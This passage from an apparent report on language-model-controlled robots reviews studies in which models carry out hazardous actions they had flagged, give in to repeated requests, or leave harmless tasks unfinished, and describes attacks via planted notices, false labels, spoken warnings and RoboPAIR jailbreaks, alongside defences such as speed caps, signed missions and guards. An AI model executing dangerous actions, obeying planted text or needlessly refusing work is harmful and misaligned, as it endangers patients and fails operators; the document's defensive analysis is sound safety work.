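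In the chat, the six models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases, but they carried it out in 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and two OpenAI models showed no measurable change.

In 73% of the unsafe runs across all settings, the model's output or visible reasoning flagged the hazard before the action. Before DeepSeek's model poured bleach into hydrochloric acid, its reasoning correctly identified the chlorine gas this would release and included a plan to mention it in the final report. Alt also scripted an operator who repeated the request up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. When a model had first declined, the repeated requests changed the outcome in 10% of chat runs and 22% of runs in which the model controlled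 the robot step by step. In those step-by-step runs, Fable 5.2 almost never followed the original instruction, but it complied after the operator repeated the request in 54 of 220. The OpenAI models never did so, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished.

The study used only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, and each model's ten runs of a task started with the objects in the same places. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

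*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, too, refused less often when they controlled a real two-armed robot. The five requests included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup. Seven leading models refused 73% of the requests when a user typed them and asked for instructions, but only 19% when the models controlled the hands of a simulated robot. Six of the models then controlled the real robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every typed request and none of its trials on the real robot.

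Some of the failures occurred because models misidentified objects. Two OpenAI models described a baby doll as a white bag or a bag of food. But Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both bottles in 21 of 22 pouring trials and tried to pour in 18 of those 21. In a separate simulated test, telling the models what the objects were didn't raise the refusal rate.

GPT-6 Astra was tested in both studies and behaved much more cautiously in Alt's, probably because the set-ups differed. Alt's models called prepared skills, could message the operator, and were given the laboratory's records or the household's notes. The models in the other study controlled the position of the robot's hands from camera images. If the set-ups do explain the difference, a buyer can't judge how safely a model will control one robot from tests of the same model on another.

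Neither study involved an attacker, so both support the conclusion that nobody's safety should depend on the model, whether or not anyone can hijack it. They also suggest a way to cause harm without changing the robot's instructions, though neither study tested it. A visitor could put a patient's cane on a pile of things the robot has been told to clear away. A filter that looks for planted text would miss this, because only the cane's position would mislead the robot.

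### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

A control function falls within functional safety if safety depends on it working continuously, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2026), a text for engineering students in Norway. A hospital that relies on the planner not to hurt anyone is therefore using it as a safety function, even if unintentionally.

IEC 61508 sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, or one needed more than once a year, each level has a band of permitted dangerous failures per hour:

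| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 in a million |
| 2 | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

A machine's risk determines which safety integrity level it needs. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the rate of dangerous failure in continuous use is equivalent to how often the hazard occurs, and has to be low enough to make the risk tolerable.

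An attack success rate can't go into this table because it is a share of attempts, not a rate over time. Converting it to failures per hour means multiplying it by the number of attempts per hour, which the attackers decide. The success rate also depends on who is attacking, and it can rise as attackers share methods that work, whereas a relay's failure rate depends on its age, load and temperature.

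A systematic fault is one that is built into a design. Every copy of the design has it, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations can't always include such faults, so the standards also set requirements for how engineers specify, write and check a system. A model's weakness to a certain sentence is a systematic fault, and somebody may be searching for the conditions that trigger it.

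A calculation with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose hospitals use 5,000 ward robots for ten hours a day, or 18.25 million operating hours a year. Each robot has 200 encounters a day with people, labels and notices, and one encounter in a million is an attempt to hijack it. The whole fleet then faces one attempt a day, or 365 a year.

If 1% of the attempts succeed, there are 3.65 hijacks a year, or 2 per 10 million operating hours. If every hijack is dangerous, this rate falls within the band for level 2, a respectable result for a machine, so a 1% success rate would look acceptable.

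Now suppose that somebody finds a sentence that works 90% of the time and publishes it. With the same robots and the same number of attempts, there are 328.5 hijacks a year. The rate is 1.8 in 100,000 per hour, which is too high even for level 1. The rate for the year depends on how long the sentence keeps working:

| Attack success over the year | Hijacks per year | Hijacks per operating hour | Level |
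|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 3.65 | 2 in 10 million | 2 |
| 90% for a week, otherwise 1% | 9.9 | 5.4 in 10 million | 2 |
| 90% for 30 days, otherwise 1% | 30.4 | 1.7 in a million | 1 |
| 90% throughout | 328.5 | 1.8 in 100,000 | None |

A maker who can update every robot within a week might therefore do better than one whose model is somewhat harder to attack but takes a month to correct. Both yearly averages understate the risk during the week of the attack, when the rate is 1.8 in 100,000 per hour. If the hospital learns of the attack in time, it could also switch the robots off.

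Several of the assumptions could be wrong. Perhaps only one hijack in twenty would injure anyone, with the rest causing harmless errors such as sending a robot to the wrong cupboard. There would then be about one injury in five and a half years at a 1% success rate and 16 a year at 90%. But a fixed share makes sense only for pranks and accidents, since someone who wants to injure a patient will choose an action that does. The number of attempts would probably also grow, because a sentence known to work attracts people who wouldn't have bothered before. Ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as many hijacks.

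The risk is also spread unevenly, so the fleet average understates it for some people. If one patient tries 20 times in a ten-hour day to talk the robot into something it shouldn't do, with a 1% chance of success each time, the expected number of hijacks on that ward is 0.2 that day, or 0.02 per hour. That is 100,000 times the fleet average, and the person in the next bed is exposed to this higher risk.

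Hospitals would be slow to learn any of this from experience. At a 1% success rate, a hospital with ten robots could expect one hijack in 137 years. Even if the whole fleet went a year without one, the hospitals could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate that year had been below about 1.6 in 10 million per robot per hour. A record like that is useful evidence about the next year when the parts in question are relays, but a model's record depends on which attackers happened to try.

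Including a model in a safety chain can also lower the rating of the whole chain. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the failure rates of the chain's components are added, and the sum must stay within the limit. Suppose a laser scanner, its controller and the brakes together fail dangerously 6 times in 100 million hours, which is level 3. If stopping the robot also requires the planner to make the right call, and the planner fails at the fleet's lower rate, the total rises to 2.6 in 10 million hours, or level 2. After the attack spreads, the chain meets no level, though the scanner and brakes work as well as before. A scanner wired directly to the brakes avoids this problem because stopping doesn't depend on the planner.

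### The case for accepting the risk

People deceive hospital staff too. A confident caller can get a nurse to reveal a patient's condition, and a tired pharmacist can misread a label without being deceived. Some models may already be harder to persuade than people. In Alt's study, OpenAI's models never gave in during the 1,131 conversations in which the operator insisted, and probably few junior nurses would refuse a supervisor that often. If a robot makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the person it replaces, it seems odd to reject it because it still makes some.

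Hospitals don't let a patient's life depend on one nurse never being fooled. They lock up dangerous drugs, require a second signature for some of them and check wristbands. Since nurses can be fooled too, it makes sense not to demand perfection from a robot, but that is no reason to remove these checks. There is reason to add more, because one trick can work on all the robots.

Someone standing beside a patient who wants to hurt her also doesn't need a robot to do it. The Physical AI Safety Institute, which argues that robots will become dangerous, accepts that today's AI systems could more easily get people to do something in the physical world than do it with a robot. This is a strong objection to stories about murder by robot, so one attempt in a million encounters may be far too high a guess.

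The objection that attackers have simpler means of hurting people is weaker for those who would never hit a patient. Strangers hijacked the recruitment startup's Twitter bot for fun, and a notice that sends a robot the wrong way can seem just as harmless to the person who tapes it up. The simple means also require the attacker to be there, whereas someone in another country could plant text in an email or a calendar and threaten thousands of robots at once to extort money from their maker. The objection therefore lowers the estimate for targeted violence much more than for pranks or blackmail.

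Refusing to use language models in robots can also lead to deaths. According to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, the researchers who jailbroke the robot dog don't want others to stop using the models in robots, and have used them to plan missions for inspecting infrastructure and responding to disasters. A robot that enters a damaged building may spare a firefighter from doing so. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson worry about the risks of such machines but also hope they will take over dangerous and monotonous work.

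This argument depends heavily on the attackers, as the invented fleet shows. Suppose the 5,000 robots prevent 50 injuries a year by delivering the right medicine more reliably and preventing back injuries among nurses. If 1% of attacks succeed and each hijack causes one injury, there are still about 46 fewer injuries a year than without the robots. If the success rate rises to 90% for a month, there are about 20 fewer, and if it is 90% all year, there are about 280 more. The people who are hurt are also different from the people who benefit, which a total doesn't show.

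A hospital can use a robot without trusting the model that controls it, by limiting what the model's output can do. Trusting the model would then only spare the hospital the drawbacks of those limits, such as some lost speed or flexibility, and this benefit is much smaller than that of having the robot.

The most general objection to the rule that nobody's safety may depend on the model is that people always trade risk against benefit. Functional safety engineers agree that they must. Lundteigen quotes the International Electrotechnical Commission's definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and explains that risk can't be zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Read literally, the rule would forbid even a dependence that caused one injury in a thousand years, which is a stricter standard than anyone applies to lifts or drugs.

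Rumaisa Azeem, one of the researchers behind the tests with wheelchairs and canes, asks that AI systems directing robots around vulnerable people meet standards at least as high as those for a new drug or medical device. Regulators can approve drugs with known side effects when the benefit is large enough, because a side effect that appeared in 1% of patients in a well-run trial will probably appear in about 1% of similar patients next year. A hospital can't assume the same of an attack's success rate, so it can't weigh the risk in the same way, and limiting the harm is a reasonable response to not knowing the rate.

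This could change, as it did with software. Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers doubted that programmable controllers were fit for safety functions, because they found wired relays easier to understand and software faults could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered them. Industry worked out how to develop and check the controllers' programs, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Engineers might one day trust language models in the same way, but the method for checking them would have to cover sentences that attackers haven't tried yet.

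## Limits enforced outside the model, and the harm they miss

Until engineers can check a language model that thoroughly, a designer can build the rest of the machine to limit the damage when an attacker controls the model's output. David C recommends putting most of the effort into fixed safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do, and less into keeping malicious text out.

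### Limits on motion

A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. For the 80 kg ward robot at 1.2 metres per second, that is ½ × 80 × 1.2² = 57.6 joules. At a quarter of that speed, 0.3 metres per second, the energy falls to a sixteenth, ½ × 80 × 0.3² = 3.6 joules, which is about the energy of a 6 kg weight dropped from 6 cm. If the motor controller limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second, its kinetic energy can't exceed 3.6 joules, whatever commands the model sends.

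A speed limiter of this kind is an independent safety function, meaning that it works regardless of what the main controller commands. To be independent, it needs its own measurement of the wheel speed and its own way of cutting the power, and the model must have no tool that can change its settings. The obstacle avoidance on the Go2 robot dog did not meet the last condition, because the model could call a function that switched it off.

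If the ward robot covers 3 km a day, it spends 42 minutes driving at 1.2 metres per second but 2 hours 47 minutes at 0.3. The hospital would therefore rather let it drive fast when nobody is near and rely on the laser scanner and the brakes. If these take 0.2 seconds to react and then slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, which is gentle enough to keep a cup upright, the robot travels 0.96 metres before it stops from full speed. The first 0.24 metres pass before it starts braking. A patient who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead still gets hit, with about 37 joules. From 0.3 metres per second, the robot stops within about 10 cm. So the scanner can't replace the speed cap near doors and beds, though it can justify a higher cap in an empty corridor.

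Energy also matters less once the robot has someone pinned. A robot at rest against a patient's leg can keep pushing, and an arm can press a hand against a bed rail at almost no speed, so the motors need a force limit as well. Zone limits keep the robot away from stairs and operating theatres, and should depend on something the planner can't influence, such as magnetic strips in the floor. Pressing an emergency stop button cuts the drive power, but the person most at risk on a ward may be in bed and unable to reach it.

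Control engineers have a more flexible arrangement, called Simplex, for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. They add a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and a small program that switches between the two. Many times a second, the program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to a safe state if the complex one kept control for another cycle. If not, the simple controller takes over.

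A ward robot heading for a wall at full speed, with ten checks a second, covers 12 cm between checks, so the simple controller has to take over when the wall is about 1.08 metres away. An attacker who controls the planner can drive the robot up to that point and no further. This guarantee holds only if the assumption about the brakes is correct. On a wet floor, where the robot might slow half as fast, the controller would have to take over about 1.8 metres from the wall, so the engineers have to calculate for the worst floor in the building.

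Limits on a machine's motion work however the model is connected to it, including when the model is a vision-language-action model. Household equipment has had similar limits for decades. A boiler's thermal cut-out shuts off the burner at a fixed temperature, and many garage doors reverse when they meet resistance, whether the command came from the owner or from a calendar invitation planted by an attacker.

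### Limits on authority

A robot can stay within all of these limits and still give the patient in bed 12 the penicillin meant for bed 14. Chepuri and Srivastava built eleven actions that were physically safe but that the operator had not authorised, such as going to the wrong room or picking up the wrong object. A gate that checked only physical safety passed all eleven. When they added a second gate that checked authorisation, none got through, and seven legitimate actions still passed. Because they had designed the eleven to be physically safe, the first gate was certain to pass them, and the result does not show how often such cases would arise.

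David C reports a rule for limiting authority from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

Taken literally, the rule would make the ward robot useless. The robot passes posters and notices all day. Visitors can put these up but have no right to move medicine, so the robot could deliver nothing after reading the first one. To follow the rule and still have a working robot, a designer has to separate the part of the system that reads text from the part that decides what the robot does.

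*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such patterns. In the simplest, the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several prepared calls and never receives any result. If a nurse says "take his tablets to bed 14", the model picks the delivery call and ordinary software carries it out. The paper describes this design as immune to prompt injection. A ward robot built this way is close to the delivery robots that hospitals had before language models, with a better way of taking orders.

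The plan-then-execute pattern leaves the model more to do. It writes the whole list of calls before it receives any outside content. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, software can check the finished plan against fixed policies before the first step runs. The list can't change once it is written, so an injection can't add a step, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still alter the inputs to the steps. The pattern also doesn't protect against an attack in the user's own request, so it wouldn't stop the man in bed 14 from talking the robot into a game.

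CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, adds control over those inputs. It builds on an older idea of splitting the agent into two models. On the ward, a delivery would go like this:

1. A logged-in nurse asks the robot to take Mr Novak's penicillin to bed 14.
2. The first model, which receives only her request, writes a short program: find the box, drive to bed 14, check the wristband, hand over the box.
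3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
4. When a line needs something from the camera, such as which box has Mr Novak's name on it, the software asks the second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
5. The software tags the answer with its source, and before each call it compares the tags with the hospital's policy.

A notice about swapped beds now has no effect, because no line of the program checks for notices. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that with this kind of split, an injection that can't add a call can still make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer. A visitor could put a false name label on another box, and the second model would return that box. The tag shows that the answer came from the camera, so a policy that accepts a medicine's identity only from the barcode scanner would stop the delivery.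 The policy would not stop it if the visitor had moved the barcode along with the label.

Tags can also miss an influence that doesn't appear in a call's inputs. In one of that paper's examples, the program branches on an answer about some private notes, and an attacker who can see which branch runs learns what the notes contain. A similar problem could arise on the ward even with no secret involved. Suppose the program takes the box to the fridge if it is labelled for cold storage, and otherwise to bed 14. An attacker who forges the label can then choose between the two destinations, although both came from the nurse's request and carry clean tags. A stricter system could also tag every call that depends on such a choice, but it would block more legitimate deliveries.

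These designs make agents less useful. Willison (2025) quotes the patterns paper's statement that the patterns deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", which the paper describes as a good trade-off. If the lift is out of order or Mr Novak is down in X-ray, and the program doesn't cover that case, the ward robot has to stop and ask. The first model could write a new program, but only from what a member of staff tells it, because the sign on the lift is untrusted. This seems acceptable for hospital deliveries, which are mostly alike, but a household robot that takes its to-do list from a whiteboard would lose much of its purpose.

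### A signed mission

AuthGuard-R, an authorisation gate by Chepuri and Srivastava, applies the same thinking to robots without relying on how the planner works. Before the robot sets off, the operator confirms and signs a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. Ordinary software then checks each action the planner proposes against the signed mission and rejects any that fall outside it. It also rejects replayed old missions and missions signed for another robot.

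The gate blocked every unauthorised action in the trials, although the two planners proposed them at very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted change in 18% of trials with fixed attacks and 20% of trials with attacks that a second model kept revising. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, followed it in 83% and 60%, respectively. A hospital that swapped one model for the other would face a very different number of bad proposals, but the gate's decisions would stay the same.

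The revising attacker targeted only the planner, and it saw the planner's replies but not the gate's decisions. The results are therefore weak evidence about attackers who study the signed mission and look for ways to cause harm within its terms. The experiments also used no robot, only a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python.

Chepuri and Srivastava found such a gap in their own mission. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but they had left that condition out, so the gate approved an unnecessary return. It rejected the same action after they added the condition. A mission that allowed "any box on the trolley, any bed on the ward" would have the same fault on a larger scale, and the gate would let the penicillin go to bed 12. The gate also depends on the robot's estimated location being correct. If the software places the robot in room 101 while it is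 in room 103, the gate can approve a handover in the wrong room.

Even on a faultless mission, a robot can make a delivery in a harmful way. It may bring Mr Novak the right tablets an hour after a nurse gave him the same dose, or put an authorised cup of tea on the blanket. A list of permitted objects and places can't cover every such situation, so some researchers use a language model to judge plans in context.

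### Guards that interpret the scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which turns general rules into specific ones for the room the robot is in. An engineer gives it a description of the robot and three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of places and objects as it works. A language model in RoboGuard, GPT-4o in the experiments, uses the rules and the map to write constraints in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, a constraint might forbid the robot from ever driving to person 1, or require it to leave a doorway after going there.

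A second stage, which contains no language model, translates the planner's proposed plan into the same notation and checks it mechanically. If the plan meets the constraints, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the guard substitutes a plan that meets them.

The team attacked a GPT-4o planner with RoboPAIR, the program that had jailbroken the Go2, using 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated environments:

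| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to the guarded system from outside | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to the guard's state and map | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner still carried out all the safe tasks, though there were only ten. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests before the team added the guard and with none afterwards. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate against the guard could still be as high as about 8%.

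These tests were adaptive, which is rare in robot studies, but RoboPAIR used only 15 calls to language models per attack, while the programs that broke published defences for office software made up to 800 tries. The rise from 2.3% to 5.2% as the attacker learned more is a reason to expect that a more persistent attacker would succeed more often. RoboGuard helped much less when Yeke and colleagues tried it with a different planner and single pictures, perhaps because a picture gives the guard much less information than a map the robot has built.

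RoboGuard's safety depends largely on its own language model, which writes the constraints that a mechanical check then enforces. When the team removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in the office environment, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. The share rose because the model wrote worse constraints, which the check enforced as exactly as before.

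*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful plans in which each step looks harmless. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated errands in between. Popular Science reports another example from the researchers, in which the robot puts somebody's medication in a cardboard box and throws the box away a few steps later. PROTEA discards objects unrelated to the plan, then checks the plan one action at a time. A language model labels each action as malicious or not, and a second call updates a written record of where everything is, so the bleach is still on record when the model judges the step of serving coffee.

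The team took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into copies of them, sometimes in one block and sometimes with five or more ordinary steps in between. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were justified, and recall, the share of harmful plans that set off an alarm. For three models, stepwise checking was worse than simply giving the judge the whole plan at once:

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
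|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% / 94% | 81% / 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% / 86% | 75% / 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% / 96% | 69% / 95% |

With PROTEA, these judges flagged a robot for approaching a rubbish bin or throwing away clean towels. Three other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, had missed between a fifth and half of the harmful plans when judging each whole plan at once, and PROTEA substantially raised their recall. So whether the method helps depends on which model is the judge.

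Nobody adapted the harmful plans in the test to get past PROTEA. Its precision would also be much lower in use, because the test contained many harmful plans and a hospital ward would have almost none. PROTEA makes two calls per step, so a ten-step delivery needs about twenty. At the 2.5 to 5 seconds that Berman and colleagues measured for a model's output, that adds 50 to 100 seconds, which is tolerable before a delivery starts but too slow once the arm is moving. One of the researchers, Shiqi Zhang, calls the system "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science. That is enough for a useful second opinion, but a hospital should want much more from its last barrier.

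### Whether an attacker can hijack the guard

A guard that contains a language model has the weakness it is supposed to guard against, but an attacker still has to get text to it. RoboGuard never passes the user's request to its own model, so a patient can't reach the guard by talking to the robot. However, Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the guard needs an accurate map and that attackers can fool the perception software that builds it. If that software copied the words on a sign into an object's name, whoever wrote the sign could put text into the guard's input.

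PROTEA's design assumes that the judge is trustworthy. But the judge reads the plan, which the attacker in effect writes after hijacking the planner. The attacker has hardly any room to persuade the judge if the plan may contain only fixed action names and known objects, but can address the judge if the planner can add comments or invent object names. A designer can easily remove most of this weakness by passing the judge only the fields it needs.

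A judge can also be wrong without any manipulation. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* compared automatic and human grading of plans for everyday tasks. Language-model judges agreed with people on easy tasks but consistently overrated plans for hard, safety-critical ones, where a hospital would need them. The paper proposes having a simulator check each complete plan before anything runs. If a plan fails the check, the system would make a limited number of attempts to repair it, then use a safe fallback if those fail.

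AuthGuard-R doesn't use a language model to make its decisions, so persuasive wording can't change them. But a model may draft the mission from the operator's words, and an operator who signs without reading carefully gives that draft full authority. It makes sense to use the fixed checks for everything that can be written as a list or a number, such as speeds, boxes and beds, and to add an interpreting guard for what remains. The interpreting guard should only be able to block actions or slow the robot down, so that someone who hijacks it can cause delays but can't permit actions the fixed checks block.

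### Asking a person

The other way to handle what rules can't express is to require human approval. Chepuri and Srivastava propose tiers, in which driving through a public corridor needs one operator's approval, entering a restricted area also needs a supervisor's, and disabling a safety interlock needs approval from a set number of people in a larger group. Each approval would cover one exact action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one room wouldn't apply to others. They haven't tested this with people, and they expect waiting for a supervisor to take longer than any computation.

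Approval requests stop being a useful check when there are too many of them. If the ward robot makes 60 deliveries a day with six calls each, and a nurse takes ten seconds to review each call, she spends an hour a day approving 360 actions that are nearly all fine. Most of the paid developers in the study that Anthropic reported approved a clearly dangerous command, and there is no obvious reason to expect a tired nurse to do better on her 300th call. An attacker can also cause this fatigue by triggering false alarms until the staff stop reading them.

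Human approval is a more useful safeguard when it is rarely needed. If a robot normally delivers medicines to the bed on the pharmacist's list, a nurse would have to approve only a change of bed, perhaps a few times a week, and would probably ask why.

The person approving a command should see text that ordinary software generates from the command and the hospital's own records, such as "penicillin, box 7, from bed 14 to bed 12, recorded allergy". The screen should not show the planner's explanation, because it can contradict the command, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and an attacker who has manipulated the planner could control what it says.

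Human approval can't protect against harm that happens in half a second. A nurse who approves a handover can't also approve each movement of the robot arm as it reaches across the bed.

### When stopping does harm

Nearly all the barriers described so far stop the robot, which gives attackers a reason to trigger a stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested short spoken warnings on four models that controlled a simulated household robot. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a cheap loudspeaker behind a shelf to play ordinary safety phrases.

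When the system prompt treated audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45 to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Different warnings in sequence worked better than repetition. With a small set of strong phrases, playing one phrase once stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in 70% of trials, playing the same phrase three times stopped it in 43%, and playing three different phrases stopped it in 90%. Three different phrases stopped Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 98.3% of trials. Steinberg and Gal think the models take different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, as a good safety engineer would treat readings from separate sensors, even though all the warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

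The robot stopped less often for claims that a camera could check. Averaged over all models and defences, a warning about an overheating motor stopped it in 10.9% of trials, and a warning about a spill on the floor in 2.4%.

The team then tried defences written into the system prompt. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average rate of full stops from 68% to 12%. But all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, so they would usually have ignored a nurse shouting that a child was in the way. Qwen mostly stopped halting, but in 88% of trials it instead acknowledged each warning without getting on with its task. Some of that stalling also occurred with no attack, and the attack accounted for about 32 percentage points of it.

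The attacks stopped the robot in 2 to 4% of trials when the operator typed commands and only other people's speech came through the microphone, compared with 5 to 14% when everything came as audio. Steinberg and Gal recommend recognising voices before the text reaches the model and using hardware interlocks, but tested neither. The trials used no physical robot.

The attack requires about as much access as standing in the robot's way, so it may seem trivial against a single ward robot. It becomes serious if someone alters a cloud transcription service that many robots share, or if the robot is carrying a patient's medicine.

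The hospital can deal with most of this outside the model. It should let anyone stop the robot, because the person shouting may be right. Software in the pharmacy can start a timer when the box leaves and page a nurse if the scanner at the bed hasn't registered it when the dose is due. The timer works the same way whether the delay was caused by a loudspeaker, a flat battery or a model that keeps acknowledging warnings.

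Stopping a robot can itself injure someone. A robot that halts in a doorway can block a resuscitation team. An arm that loses power while handing over hot tea may drop it before the patient has hold of it. A humanoid falls over when its power is cut, and some weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg). According to Popular Science, the German company Neura Robotics is reportedly designing its robots to fold up on the spot if a joint breaks and they can't keep their balance, since that is safer than an uncontrolled fall towards a person.

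Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the safe state is at each moment of a task, and the simple controller needs a few verified movements besides braking. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate rejects every ordinary action when something such as the clock or the network fails, but it still allows a few emergency actions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and calling for help. On the ward, these might include lowering the cup onto the robot's tray and rolling to the side of the corridor at 0.3 metres per second.

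An attacker could try to trigger any emergency movement, so each one needs its own narrow conditions. For example, a robot arm should release force if it is pressing on a patient's chest, but not if it is holding her up. If the engineers can't identify a safe state for every moment of lifting a patient, the robot shouldn't lift patients, even if its model performs well in tests.

### What each barrier leaves

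The barriers in this table are for the ward robot, and each assumes that an attacker controls the planner completely.

| Hazard | Barrier that still holds | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into someone | Speed cap near doors and beds, scanner connected directly to the brakes | A bump of up to 3.6 joules, and body parts above or below the scanner's beam |
| The robot or its arm pins someone | Force limits in the motor controllers | Sharp or hot objects, which injure at low force |
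| The robot enters a dangerous area | Zone limits that use floor markers | Any harm it can do in the areas where it is allowed |
| Medicine goes to the wrong patient | Signed delivery list, and a box that opens only for the matching wristband | An error in the list, or the wrong tablets inside a correctly labelled box |
| The right medicine comes at the wrong time | Box stays locked if the ward's records show a recent dose | A dose that nobody recorded |
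| Hot tea spills on a patient | Lidded cups, and a sensor that refuses drinks above a safe temperature | Little, if staff use the cups |
| The robot takes away a cane or walking frame | Gripper that closes only on tagged trays and boxes | A cane that somebody has laid across a tray |
| Harmless steps add up to a harmful one | Software that tracks what is on each tray, with an interpreting guard as a second check | Combinations that neither the software nor the guard covers |
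| False warnings keep the robot halted | Delivery timer that pages a nurse | The delay until she arrives |
| Stopping is itself dangerous | Simple controller with a verified safe movement for each stage of the task | Situations for which the engineers defined none |

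## What law, standards and official guidance require

A hospital might add such barriers out of prudence, but the law also requires some of this work. How much it requires depends partly on what the maker could have foreseen, and prompt injection is now public knowledge.

### Misuse that a maker can foresee

European law has long required machine manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. If workers are likely to reach past a guard to free a jammed part, the manufacturer has to deal with that in the design and can't simply forbid it in the manual.

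The man in bed 14 who draws the ward robot into a game fits this definition quite well, because people like to find out what a talking machine will do. A visitor who tapes up a false notice fits it less well, because he isn't using the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers him separately. It requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, a summary by the Swedish research institute RISE, describes this as a requirement to withstand deliberate attempts to create hazards, but the regulation adds the qualification "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks".

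A maker would struggle to argue that the notice was unforeseeable. Chepuri and Srivastava published nearly the same attack on a hospital delivery robot in 2026, and the NCSC has publicly doubted that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness. Anyone preparing a risk assessment could easily find both. The maker doesn't need to have foreseen the notice's exact wording, just as a car maker can foresee crashes without knowing where they will happen.

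The word "reasonably" still leaves room for interpretation. A maker could argue that nobody is likely to attack a robot that only delivers meals. That argument is harder to make if the robot carries medicine, and harder still after the first prank in a real hospital, because the instructions must warn against wrong uses "that experience has shown might occur".

A maker who foresees a danger doesn't have to abandon the product, but the Machinery Regulation requires makers to reduce risks through design and safeguards, then warn users about the risk that remains. A warning does little against prompt injection, because a hospital visitor carrying a notice with injected instructions won't read the manual, and the hospital can't keep strangers' text off the ward.

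### What nine agencies advised

The closest thing to an official international position is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies represent the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls something physical, such as a dam, a building's heating or a door lock.

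The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment, because it may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions by itself and can mislead operators by inventing plausible but false answers or data. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. They say cybersecurity risks could endanger people, but they don't base their advice about safety decisions on that danger.

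A maker could one day answer the agencies' concern about unreliability with test results showing that its model almost never invents anything. Those results would not answer the argument about hijacking, which concerns deliberate attacks. Both arguments lead to the same conclusion, but the agencies did not write in their guidance that prompt injection rules out language models.

They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual work, and operators should set thresholds for doing so. For the ward robot, conventional automation might be fixed routes and a touchscreen for choosing the bed, and manual work would be a nurse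 with a trolley. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. A threshold based on performance would also miss some attacks, because a hijacked robot can still finish its proper deliveries, as some did in the simulated kitchen.

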